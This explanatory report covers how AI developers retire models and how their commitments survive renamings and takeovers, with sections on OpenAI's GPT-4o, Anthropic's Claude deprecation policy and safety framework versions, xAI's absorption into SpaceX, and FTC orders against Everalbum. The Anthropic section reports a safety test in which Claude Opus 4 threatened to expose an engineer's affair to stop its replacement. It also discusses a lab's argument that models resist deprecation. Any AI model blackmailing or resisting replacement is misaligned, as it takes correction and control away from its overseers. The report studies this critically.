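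Whether the duty extends to the weights depends on how relevant they are and how burdensome they would be to keep. There is a good argument that it does, because the model's behaviour is central to the claim and keeping a copy costs very little compared with training a model. To recreate a conversation, an expert would also need the system prompt, the filters, the sampling settings and anything ChatGPT had remembered about the user. Because a model's answers vary, the expert would have to run each exchange many times and report how often the dangerous answer appeared.

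OpenAI did not mention the weights or the lawsuits when it announced the retirement. Plaintiffs would be wise to ask OpenAI to keep specific versions of the model, identified by date, and to seek a court order if it will not agree. Courts can issue broad preservation orders. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover the model itself, and OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

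If a company loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the company meant to keep it from its opponent. OpenAI would therefore face much milder consequences if it deleted the model carelessly, as part of a routine process, than if it did so to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence, but they would still be without the model.

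Researchers have no comparable right to ask for a copy. GPT-5's first snapshot closes on 11 December, and GPT-4o's last ones close in January. After that, outsiders will be unable to repeat the Center's test on either model through OpenAI's ordinary API.

### Customers' own versions

Businesses could fine-tune GPT-4o on their own examples, for instance to answer questions in the style of their support staff. They depend on OpenAI to run these fine-tuned versions and cannot move them elsewhere. OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned version available only as long as its base model, so those built on GPT-4o are also due to stop working in January 2027.

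OpenAI's wording is confusing. It wrote in May 2026 that it would disable fine-tuned models only when it had "deprecated" the base model. But deprecation is only the announcement of a model's retirement, and Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that customers' versions were still running after it. OpenAI's page also has older notices assuring customers that retiring a base model would not affect their fine-tuned versions. Those notices applied only to earlier retirements, but a customer who searches the page for reassurance will find them.

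The customer cannot transfer the old version to a new model. It has to train a replacement on its original examples and repeat its own safety checks, because results from a fine-tuned GPT-4o are weak evidence of how a different model will behave after the same training. It has little time to do this, because OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, about a week before GPT-4o closes. OpenAI also scheduled Evals, its platform for testing models, to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them to another tool before they could check a replacement.

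## Claude Opus 3 is retired under a written retirement policy

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, sets out what the company will keep, including model weights, and what it will record when it retires a model. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. It left regular service on 5 January 2026.

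### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic will preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It will do the same for models in significant internal use, but only "moving forward", which may leave out internal models it stopped using before November 2025.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models. The company doesn't commit to acting on those preferences. It will keep the transcripts and its analysis of the deployment in a "post-deployment report", which it promises to preserve but hasn't committed to publishing.

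The policy gives four reasons for taking this trouble:

- Some models have behaved badly in safety tests when they faced replacement.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers lose the chance to study old models and compare them with new ones.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

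Anthropic tried out the interview on a model it calls Claude Sonnet 3.6, a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company's list of retirements identifies the model only as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a support page. Anthropic's *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations* suggests, for example, that users ask a new model to review their favourite old conversations and write itself instructions based on them.

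### The tests behind the safety reason

The safety reason is based on tests in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the best-known scenario, Anthropic had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, gave it access to emails, and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

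Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new model as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values. The rate was higher when the new model's values seemed to differ.

Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate therefore comes from an artificial scenario and is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. The test does show that the prospect of replacement can trigger dangerous behaviour in at least one widely used model.

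Anthropic responds partly by training models to react better and partly by making real retirements less threatening. A model that has learned the company will keep its weights may have less reason to resist replacement. That is plausible, but the policy cites no test of it. Researchers could run the blackmail scenario with and without an email about the preservation promise and compare how often the model resorts to blackmail.

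### Opus 3 and the models after it

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that paying subscribers can still use Opus 3 on claude.ai and that developers can apply for API access. Anthropic says it intends to approve applications liberally.

In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" without a user's prompt. Anthropic suggested a blog and promised to post its essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays and can veto any of them, but they post the rest unedited.

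These arrangements go well beyond the November policy, and Anthropic does not commit to repeating them for other models. They also make the meaning of "retired" less clear, because Anthropic otherwise uses the word for models that are no longer available.

For later models, the easiest promise to check is the separate one of at least 60 days' notice. Anthropic kept it every time.

| Model | Notice | Retirement date | Days of notice |
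|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 Dec 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 Feb 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 |

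Claude 3 Haiku remained available on another host after April. The dates also don't cover the chat app. The developer Hong writes in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the claude.ai menu on 15 May 2026, more than four months before developers received notice.

The interviews are much harder to check. The retirement list gives dates and replacements for the seven models after Opus 3 but does not mention interviews or reports. Anthropic may have carried out all the interviews, but outsiders cannot tell because the company never promised to publish them.

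The list also no longer shows which model Anthropic originally recommended as the replacement for Opus 3. The June 2025 entry recommends Claude Opus 4.8, which came out eleven months after that notice. Anthropic evidently updates old entries, which helps customers who need a working replacement today but makes the list less useful as a historical record.

### The objection that retirement damages alignment

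Anima Labs, a research lab founded by Antra Tessera and a researcher known as Janus, thinks companies should not withdraw models like Opus 3 at all. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) counts a model as partly deprecated if it is available only through a cumbersome approval process. By that definition, Opus 3 is partly deprecated on the API.

Tessera and Janus argue that retiring models that object could harm alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They reason that developers may need very capable models to cooperate, because nobody knows whether force alone can control them. Cooperation depends on trust, and new models learn from text about how companies treated earlier ones. If companies retire models that object, later models may learn to treat their developers as adversaries. Training models not to object would not solve this, they argue, because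 it could hide the drive for self-preservation without removing it, which would make models harder to evaluate.

They also consider preserving a model's weights an inadequate remedy, because the company may never bring it back, and in the meantime the model's users and working relationships move elsewhere.

The lab's newer evidence comes from its researchers' conversations with models about deprecation. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 20 November 2026) opens with an answer in which Claude Opus 4 describes "a tightening" and "a pulling-back" at the thought of ending. Older Claude models in particular showed a strong aversion to deprecation, while newer models were significantly less averse. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer in ways that damage them.

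This evidence only weakly supports so large a claim. Models learn from human writing, which often expresses fear of death, so they can easily produce moving language about an ending. Anthropic warns that a model's interview answers depend on the context and on how far the model trusts the interviewer. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any result would fit if strong aversion shows that deprecation does harm and weak aversion shows that models have adapted to the harm. It would help to measure the supposed damage independently, for example by testing whether models trained on more text about retirements are more deceptive. The essay is also, by its own description, an unfinished draft, and the lab's founders had not reviewed it.

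The narrower claim, that some models resist replacement, is much better supported, since Anthropic's own blackmail tests point the same way.

Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with their number. This makes sense because even a rarely used model occupies a minimum number of chips. A model that needs 16 chips at $2 an hour, for example, would cost about $280,000 a year to keep ready, whether it received ten requests a day or ten thousand. Ten such models would cost ten times as much. Anthropic would also need staff and up-to-date filters for each one, and it couldn't use those chips for models in greater demand.

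Tessera and Janus reply that Amazon's Bedrock service could host old models for customers who pay for dedicated capacity in advance. They add that when Anthropic withdrew the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still more popular than many newer models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the preservation policy as going beyond anything at other labs, but the post also includes the objection that OpenAI kept around a hundred models in its API.

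On the same invented figures, running a stored model for a week of tests would cost about $5,400. Cost is therefore a poor reason to refuse occasional access for research, though it is a good reason not to offer every old model to everyone all year.

### What preserved weights give an auditor

The policy keeps the model intact, so a court or regulator with the power to demand a later examination could still get one. The policy itself gives outsiders no right to that week of tests, and anyone without such power needs Anthropic's permission. The company hopes to make past models public again but has set no date.

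Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 because people liked it and found it interesting to study. An investigator may have more use for a model that did something wrong, such as Opus 4, the model in the blackmail tests. Anthropic has not committed to keeping Opus 4 available.

Even with access, an auditor may struggle to repeat an old test exactly. Many evaluations fix the "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, but Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. To rerun a 2024 test of Opus 3 at its original temperature, a researcher has to use an older version of the API, for as long as Anthropic supports one.

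### When a new model needs a full assessment

A customer who moves from a retired Claude model to its replacement also needs to know how thoroughly Anthropic tested the new one. Until February 2026, the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, specified this in numbers.

Under the version 2 series of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it had at least four times the earlier model's "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. A model also met the standard once six months of improvements from further training and better prompting had accumulated. The policy required no further testing for models that did not meet the standard.

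Suppose the last fully assessed model had 100 units of effective compute and Anthropic then built models with 180, 300 and 420 units within six months. The 420-unit model would need a full assessment because it exceeds 400, although it has only 1.4 times the effective compute of the previous model. Small increases therefore add up under this rule, whereas Google's published comparisons of each Gemini model with its predecessor could hide a gradual change.

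The interval was originally three months. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval to six months in the new version of the policy. It said the extra time would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a fair reason, but the episode also shows how easily a company can change a voluntary deadline after missing it.

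Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the fourfold rule. It instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all models the company offers to the public at that time. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a discussion of a new public model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report.

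This helps with older models, because each report has to cover them for as long as they remain in service. But "significantly" has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic decides what counts. A model that falls just short and is released a week after one report could be in service for almost six months before the next report covers it.

Anthropic has tested more than this minimum requires. When it released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, it tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or automate AI research, and whether it was seriously misaligned. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the abilities of Anthropic's most capable model. The rule had changed again two days earlier, when version 3.3 revised how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports.

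### An older model under a rewritten policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy while Claude Opus 4 was in service. The model's snapshot is dated 14 May 2025, the day version 2.2 of the policy took effect. By the time the model was retired on 15 June 2026, Anthropic had issued versions 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.

Version 3.0 has no clause keeping older models under the terms in force at their release. Its Risk Reports cover every public model, and its other promises describe what the company will do from then on. Version 3.0 therefore governed Opus 4 from 24 February 2026, and customers who had chosen the model under version 2.2 had no say in the change.

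Some of the protection continued. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, a set of safeguards that includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for model weights. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these safeguards, although "specifics may change".

Anthropic dropped a more basic promise in version 3.0. In the version 2 series, it had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It promises to delay development or deployment only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic argues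 that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, finds it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. Both points can be true. Honesty about a promise the company no longer expects to keep is useful to the next customer, but it does nothing for people who have already acted on that promise.

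Outsiders can see which version of the policy applied on a given day. Version 3.0 requires the board to approve any change, and Anthropic must publish the change by its effective date and record the differences. Anthropic keeps earlier versions online, many with the changes marked. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026. The policy also provides for an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. A reviewer covering 2026 up to early December would have to apply six versions, each to the period when it was in force.

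A Risk Report may cover an older model only briefly. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a misalignment chapter of more than 60 pages, about one of which covers models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Concentrating on the most capable models is sensible, but a customer still using Sonnet 4.5 that month would have found little about it there.

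### Security for stored weights

Risk Reports don't have to cover a retired model unless Anthropic still uses it internally in a way that adds significant risk. The reports must describe security measures only for the models they cover, so Anthropic has no general duty to report how it protects Opus 4's stored weights. The preservation policy does not mention security.

There is still a good argument that the duty to protect the weights continues after retirement. In version 3.0, the ASL-3 safeguards apply to AI systems that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, and retirement does not remove that ability. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters. Anthropic released Opus 3 under a less demanding standard, so the argument supports less protection for it. Anthropic can guard a stored model more easily than one in service because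 fewer people and machines need access to it.

For a few months, Anthropic's duty to secure model weights could have conflicted with its promise to keep them. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic would, as a last resort, delete the weights of a model it could not adequately secure. In November 2025 the company promised to preserve the weights of all its public models and made no exception for this case. Version 3.0 dropped the deletion rule, which ended the conflict and left the promise to preserve weights in place.

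The promise to preserve the weights lasts for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It would still apply after a sale of Anthropic's shares, but if Anthropic sold its models and then dissolved, the promise would end just as a new owner took control of the weights.

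## xAI is absorbed into SpaceX

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has changed its owner once and its name twice since it made its main safety promises, while Grok has kept its name. In July 2025 xAI signed one chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI models, and that December it published a safety framework. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026. A new framework took effect on 30 June in the name of "xAI LLC", six days before the company became SpaceXAI. It is now SpaceXSI.

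### From xAI to SpaceXSI

| Date | Event | Name used for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | consumer terms for Grok | xAI, L.L.C. |
| July 2025 | signature of one chapter of the EU code | xAI |
| 30 December 2025 | safety framework | xAI |
| 2 February 2026 | acquisition by SpaceX | X.AI Holdings Corp. |
| 10 April 2026 | new consumer terms | X.AI LLC |
| 12 May 2026 | new business terms | X.AI LLC |
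| 30 June 2026 | new safety framework | xAI LLC |
| 6 July 2026 | first renaming | SpaceXAI |
| 8 July 2026 | release of Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI |
| 4 October 2026 | Musk announces a second renaming | SpaceXSI |
| 27 October 2026 | new consumer and business terms | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC |

Some of these names are brands and others are legal entities. On 6 May 2026, Musk announced that xAI would be dissolved as a standalone company and become part of SpaceX (Ashraf, 2026, *SpaceXAI Takes Off*). US trademark office records show an application for the name SPACEXAI on the same day (USPTO, 2026). Six days later, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses still named X.AI LLC as the contracting party. Musk was evidently describing a reorganisation, because a company that legally dissolves settles its debts and ceases to exist, and X.AI LLC was still signing up customers.

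Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the company unveiled its new name and logo in a post on X in July. According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), a user on X later asked about changing the name to SpaceXSI, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change". The new name follows the Trump administration's term for AI. Musk gave no date, but the terms of service included the new name 23 days later.

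Even the operating company's name has varied. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) uses "xAI, L.L.C.", the consumer version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) uses "X.AI LLC", and the June framework uses "xAI LLC". These are probably three spellings of one company's name, but searching a court database or company register for one exact spelling could miss some results.

### What a takeover does to existing duties

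A company that changes its name remains the same legal entity. It keeps its contracts, debts and pending lawsuits, and a regulator can still fine it for what it did under the old name. The effect of a takeover depends on how the buyer carries it out. The table again uses the invented companies Alder and Birch.

| Event | Who owes Alder's existing duties afterwards |
|---|---|
| Alder changes its name to Cedar | the same company, as Cedar |
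| Birch buys Alder's shares | Alder; Birch does not normally owe them as a shareholder |
| Alder merges into Birch | Birch, automatically, because Alder no longer exists |
| Birch buys Alder's models and brand | Alder, except for duties that Birch accepts or the law imposes |

An asset purchase is the riskiest of these for anyone relying on a safety commitment, because Birch may get the models while the duties stay with Alder, which has no models left. American courts make some exceptions and can hold the buyer responsible if it agreed to take on the liabilities, if the deal was a merger in all but name, if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or if the parties used the sale to cheat creditors. A statute that applies to whoever provides a model also binds Birch from the day it becomes the provider, but does not make it liable for Alder's earlier breaches.

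A merger transfers obligations that a court could enforce, but voluntary commitments such as safety frameworks and summit pledges usually create none. The surviving company inherits such a promise only in the sense that it now speaks for the company that made it, and it can withdraw the promise as freely as its predecessor could. If it leaves the promise on its website while selling the product, customers can reasonably assume the new owner is making it too, and a consumer-protection agency could act if the promise is false. A company that buys the seller's assets but never repeats its promise has not made that promise.

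### What SpaceX acquired

SpaceX merged with xAI's parent company and left the operating company in place. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) uses "xAI" to mean the parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., but in Grok's terms of service the name meant X.AI LLC, the company that dealt with users.

The agreement provides for two mergers, one immediately after the other. First, a temporary SpaceX subsidiary merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., making it wholly owned by SpaceX. X.AI Holdings Corp. then merged into another SpaceX subsidiary, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. X.AI Holdings Corp., the parent company in 2025, therefore no longer exists. Under the agreement, its own terms and Nevada law determine the effects of the mergers. In Nevada, as in other American states, the surviving company takes on the liabilities of the one that disappears.

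X.AI LLC was not a party to the agreement. Its contracts and promises stayed with it, and only the companies above it changed. Any promises X.AI Holdings Corp. had made itself passed to X.AI Holdings LLC. Neither merger made SpaceX, the company at the top of the group, responsible for X.AI LLC's promises. The agreement's nine articles cover matters such as share exchanges, tax and closing conditions, and none is devoted to safety policies.

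The October change is harder to classify. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers describes SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as a Nevada company, as X.AI LLC was. X.AI LLC most likely changed its name, in which case all its duties continue, but the terms do not mention X.AI LLC. If SpaceX instead created a new company and moved Grok into it, the effect on older duties would depend on how it transferred Grok. Nevada's business register should show which happened, because a renamed company keeps its registration and filing history.

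### Two frameworks, six months apart

xAI (2025) dated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework 30 December 2025, two days before a California law that requires large developers to publish such a document took effect. xAI (2026) is the version effective from 30 June 2026. They differ a great deal.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted questions on biology and chemistry | model answers fewer than 1 in 20 | no number |
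| Dishonesty on a test called MASK | less than 1 in 2 | no number |
| Named benchmarks | five | none |
| Decision to release | benefits may outweigh a risk found by a benchmark | only if xAI judges the risks acceptable |
| Full risk assessment | no fixed interval | at least once a year |
| Harmful manipulation | not a separate area | one of four main areas |
| Theft of model weights | protection against non-state actors | a security goal that also covers insiders and state-backed attackers |
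| Staff reports of violations | anonymous, with protection from retaliation | "employee escalation", without those guarantees |
| Benchmark results at major releases | xAI "may" share them | no provision |
| Law or code mentioned | California's act | the EU code |

Most importantly, the June framework drops the two numerical thresholds. Under the December framework, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which is at most nine on a test of 200. Someone who ran the same test under the June framework could count the answers but could not say whether the model had passed.

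The old thresholds also had weaknesses. xAI had written the biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for internal use, so outsiders had to trust the result xAI reported. They could have checked the honesty threshold more easily because MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, is a published benchmark. But that threshold was lenient: a model that lied in 49 out of 100 cases would have passed. xAI had said it planned to add more thresholds, but six months later it had removed both existing ones.

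The rule that replaces them sounds stricter. xAI "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. In December, it had said that a model's expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The new rule contains no such exception, but xAI decides what "acceptable" means. The June framework refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving any, though xAI may have more precise criteria internally. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which xAI signed in 2024 and which call on companies to set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable.

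Other changes are improvements. The December framework relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse for cyberattacks, because outside tests had put xAI's models below the level of a human professional. By June, xAI considered frontier models capable enough to give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it described tests of hacking ability, training to refuse hacking requests, filters, and monitoring of models in use. It also promised yearly assessments and set a broader goal for protecting model weights. Keeping the December safeguards unchanged would have meant relying on an outdated estimate of what the models could do.

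xAI dropped its explicit promise that staff could report violations anonymously and without retaliation. California's act protects whistleblowers whether or not a company promises to, so employees it covers lost less than the comparison suggests.

There is no good evidence that the takeover caused any of this. The four main risk areas in the June framework come from the EU code, which xAI had signed before SpaceX acquired the company. In both versions, xAI reserves the right to change its approach. Neither version has a clause on a new owner or a new name, so the merger alone would not have changed the framework.

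### Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI introduced Grok 4.5 two days after the July renaming, jointly with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that was about to become a SpaceX subsidiary. The companies described the model as "built for coding, agentic tasks and knowledge" work, according to Peers in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. Trade press reported that the model was released without a model card.

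The June framework covers "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok", so the company's new name was no reason to exclude Grok 4.5. It requires xAI to evaluate a model before releasing it publicly and to document the results, but not to publish them. The December version was hardly firmer, because it listed benchmark results among the things xAI "may" publish. xAI could therefore have run the tests and followed its framework without publishing a card, but outsiders cannot tell whether it ran them. Any duty to publish a card had to come from elsewhere, such as California's act.

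The framework is xAI's promise about its own models, and Cursor is not a party to it. If Cursor offers Grok 4.5 in its own product, with its own system prompt and filters, xAI's test results may not apply to what Cursor's customers are using.

### An old name on the Commission's list

The EU's code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies sign it voluntarily to show how they will comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories and adds that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

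On 9 September 2026, two months after xAI became SpaceXAI, the company was still listed as xAI on the Commission's list of signatories. If only its name changed, the company is still bound to whatever extent it was before, just as Zhipu's Seoul commitments still apply to Z.ai. The Commission says it updates the list as it confirms signatures, so it may not update the names of existing signatories.

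The entry also does not prove that the signature covers Grok's current provider. The Commission lists companies by their everyday names, such as "Google" and "Microsoft", so a reader cannot tell whether "xAI" meant X.AI LLC or its parent. The signed form that each company sends to the Commission would be better evidence. If X.AI LLC signed and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, only a correction is needed. If the provider is a new company, it may have to sign for itself.

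A lapse would have limited consequences. The AI Act applies to model providers whether or not they have signed the code, and a company without a valid signature would have to demonstrate compliance another way. The June framework also uses the code's terms and cites it by name, which suggests the company still meant to follow the safety chapter eleven months after it signed.

### Who answers for Grok

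SpaceX describes responsibility for Grok differently depending on the context. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for selling shares to the public, uses "we" for SpaceX and all its consolidated subsidiaries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* quotes the company's warning to investors about allegations that "our AI products" had created sexual images of people without their consent and content showing children in sexualised contexts. But according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), SpaceX attributed the regulatory risks to its xAI subsidiary, mentioning the EU's AI Act and frontier AI laws in California and New York.

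These descriptions are compatible. A company has to tell investors in its prospectus about losses anywhere in the group, because a fine against a subsidiary reduces the value of the parent's shares. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* notes that such warnings are routine and legally required, and that some of the problems may never arise. SpaceX does not admit fault or agree to take on its subsidiary's duties by including such a warning.

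The complaints about images also span the takeover. They began in January 2026, before the merger, and xAI restricted Grok in response. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the restrictions appeared to have slowed the abuse without stopping it. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even after users warned that those people had not consented. In April, NBC News found that it was still generating such images in public. A regulator or plaintiff would therefore have to establish who ran the service on each date, and whether SpaceX took part in decisions made after February.

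Users have a contract with SpaceXSI but not with SpaceX. The October consumer terms also extend some protections to X, Cursor and SpaceX, including the rule that most disputes must go to courts in two Texas counties, but these affiliates do not take on SpaceXSI's obligations to users. People who use Grok inside X come under X's terms instead, so two people using the same model may have contracts with different companies.

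Users would probably struggle to enforce the safety framework through the consumer terms. The terms define the entire agreement as the terms themselves and any additional written agreements with the user, and it is unclear whether a published policy counts as either. SpaceXSI provides the service "as is" and generally limits its liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. It can also assign the terms to another company "without restriction", so a future buyer of Grok could take over the contracts with users without adopting the framework.

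Business customers have somewhat better protection. In its *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, SpaceXSI promises not to train models on their content, subject to its disclosures and the customer's settings, and to delete it within 30 days, with some exceptions. It also warrants that the service will work materially as its documentation describes. A customer can enforce these promises against the company that made them, so the exact identity of SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC matters more here than the brand on the website.

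SpaceX has since made at least one safety promise more directly, by taking xAI's place among the companies that agreed in December to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord. A promise by the parent company is more durable, because SpaceX would still be the company that made it even if it renamed or replaced its AI subsidiary.

A New Mexico lawsuit from December 2026 names several of the companies. This is sensible, because a plaintiff may not know which of them controlled Grok at the relevant time and could lose the case by suing the wrong one. Naming a company does not establish that it is liable. To hold a parent liable for a subsidiary's conduct, a plaintiff normally has to show that the parent took part in that conduct, or that it ignored the separation between the two companies so thoroughly that a court should ignore it too. Musk's statement that xAI would no longer be a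 separate company might support that argument, but the terms weaken it because they continued to name a separate LLC.

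## Everalbum and Twitter: orders that follow a renamed company

Someone who sues over Grok may first have to work out which of several companies ran it on a given date. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoids much of this difficulty by writing its orders to cover a company's later names and forms. Many are *consent orders*, which a company accepts to settle a case, usually without admitting the allegations, and which the FTC can enforce with civil penalties. The FTC issued consent orders against the photo company Everalbum in 2021 and Twitter in 2022, and both orders continued to apply after the companies changed their names.

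### From Ever to Paravision

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. In February 2017 it added face recognition, which grouped users' photos by the people in them. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the feature was on by default, and users outside three US states and the EU could not turn it off until April 2019, although a help page implied that it ran only with their permission. Everalbum also told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them until at least October 2019.

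Everalbum used its users' photos to build a second business, a service for businesses that it first called Ever AI and later renamed Paravision. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from those photos with public datasets to make four training sets. It discarded the technology it developed from the first two. The fourth contained only faces from users who had switched face recognition on, and Everalbum used the resulting technology in both its app and the business service.

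### What the Everalbum order requires

The FTC proposed its order in January 2021 and made it final on 7 May. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines the respondent, the party that must obey, as Everalbum, Inc., its trading names Ever and Paravision, and its "successors and assigns". A successor takes the company's place, for example through a merger, and an assign receives its rights or property.

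| Duty | Deadline or duration |
|---|---|
| Delete photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Delete numerical descriptions of faces made without express consent | 90 days |
| Delete models developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' faces | 90 days |
| Report a merger, sale, dissolution or similar change | 14 days after the change |
| Give a copy of the order to any new entity that results | for 10 years |
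| Comply with the order as a whole | 20 years, or longer if the government sues over a breach |

In September 2021, four months after the order became final, Everalbum changed its legal name to Paravision, Inc. The order already included the new name, so a search for "Paravision" finds it, but the company would have remained bound without that because it was still the same legal entity. The 14-day rule gives creation, merger, sale and dissolution as examples of changes to report, but not a simple change of name. However, the company had to list all its business names in a sworn report after one year, and it disclosed the change there.

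The duty to delete models was unusual. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called it "an important course correction", because the agency had previously let companies keep algorithms that owed much of their value to improperly obtained data. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* notes that Everalbum paid no fine. Losing the models was therefore its main penalty.

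The definition of those models makes no exception for consent, so it covers even the technology built from the fourth training set, whose users had turned face recognition on. That is defensible, because someone who wants an app to sort family photos has not necessarily agreed to help train a commercial product. An order like this would also override a company's promise to keep its models, such as Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of every public Claude model.

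The order required Paravision to delete its models but did not mention copies that its customers might already have had.

### Whether the newer models owe anything to the deleted ones

Paravision's statements about Ever data became more specific over time. In 2020, the company acknowledged in *Why We Are Closing the Ever Photo Storage Service* that it had used the data to train models for business customers, and promised to delete the photos and train no more models on them. The promise did not cover the existing models. After the settlement, the company said its September 2020 model used no data from Ever users, according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*.

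In a May 2022 report, Paravision declared under penalty of perjury that the technology it sold "was not trained on" information collected through Ever. It listed public datasets, consenting employees and outside suppliers as its sources of images. The FTC published the report, but not the separate sworn statements in which Paravision confirmed the deletions.

If a developer fine-tunes an old model on new images, the resulting model still depends on the old training data. Nothing suggests that Paravision did this, but the order would cover such a model because of the words "in part". It is less clear whether it would cover a new model trained on labels that an old model had produced.

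Paravision must produce records within ten days of a written request from the FTC, which can also interview employees who agree to it. The order requires the company to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance, but it does not specifically mention training logs, which would show the weights and datasets used for each model. It also does not require an outside assessor or a technical test.

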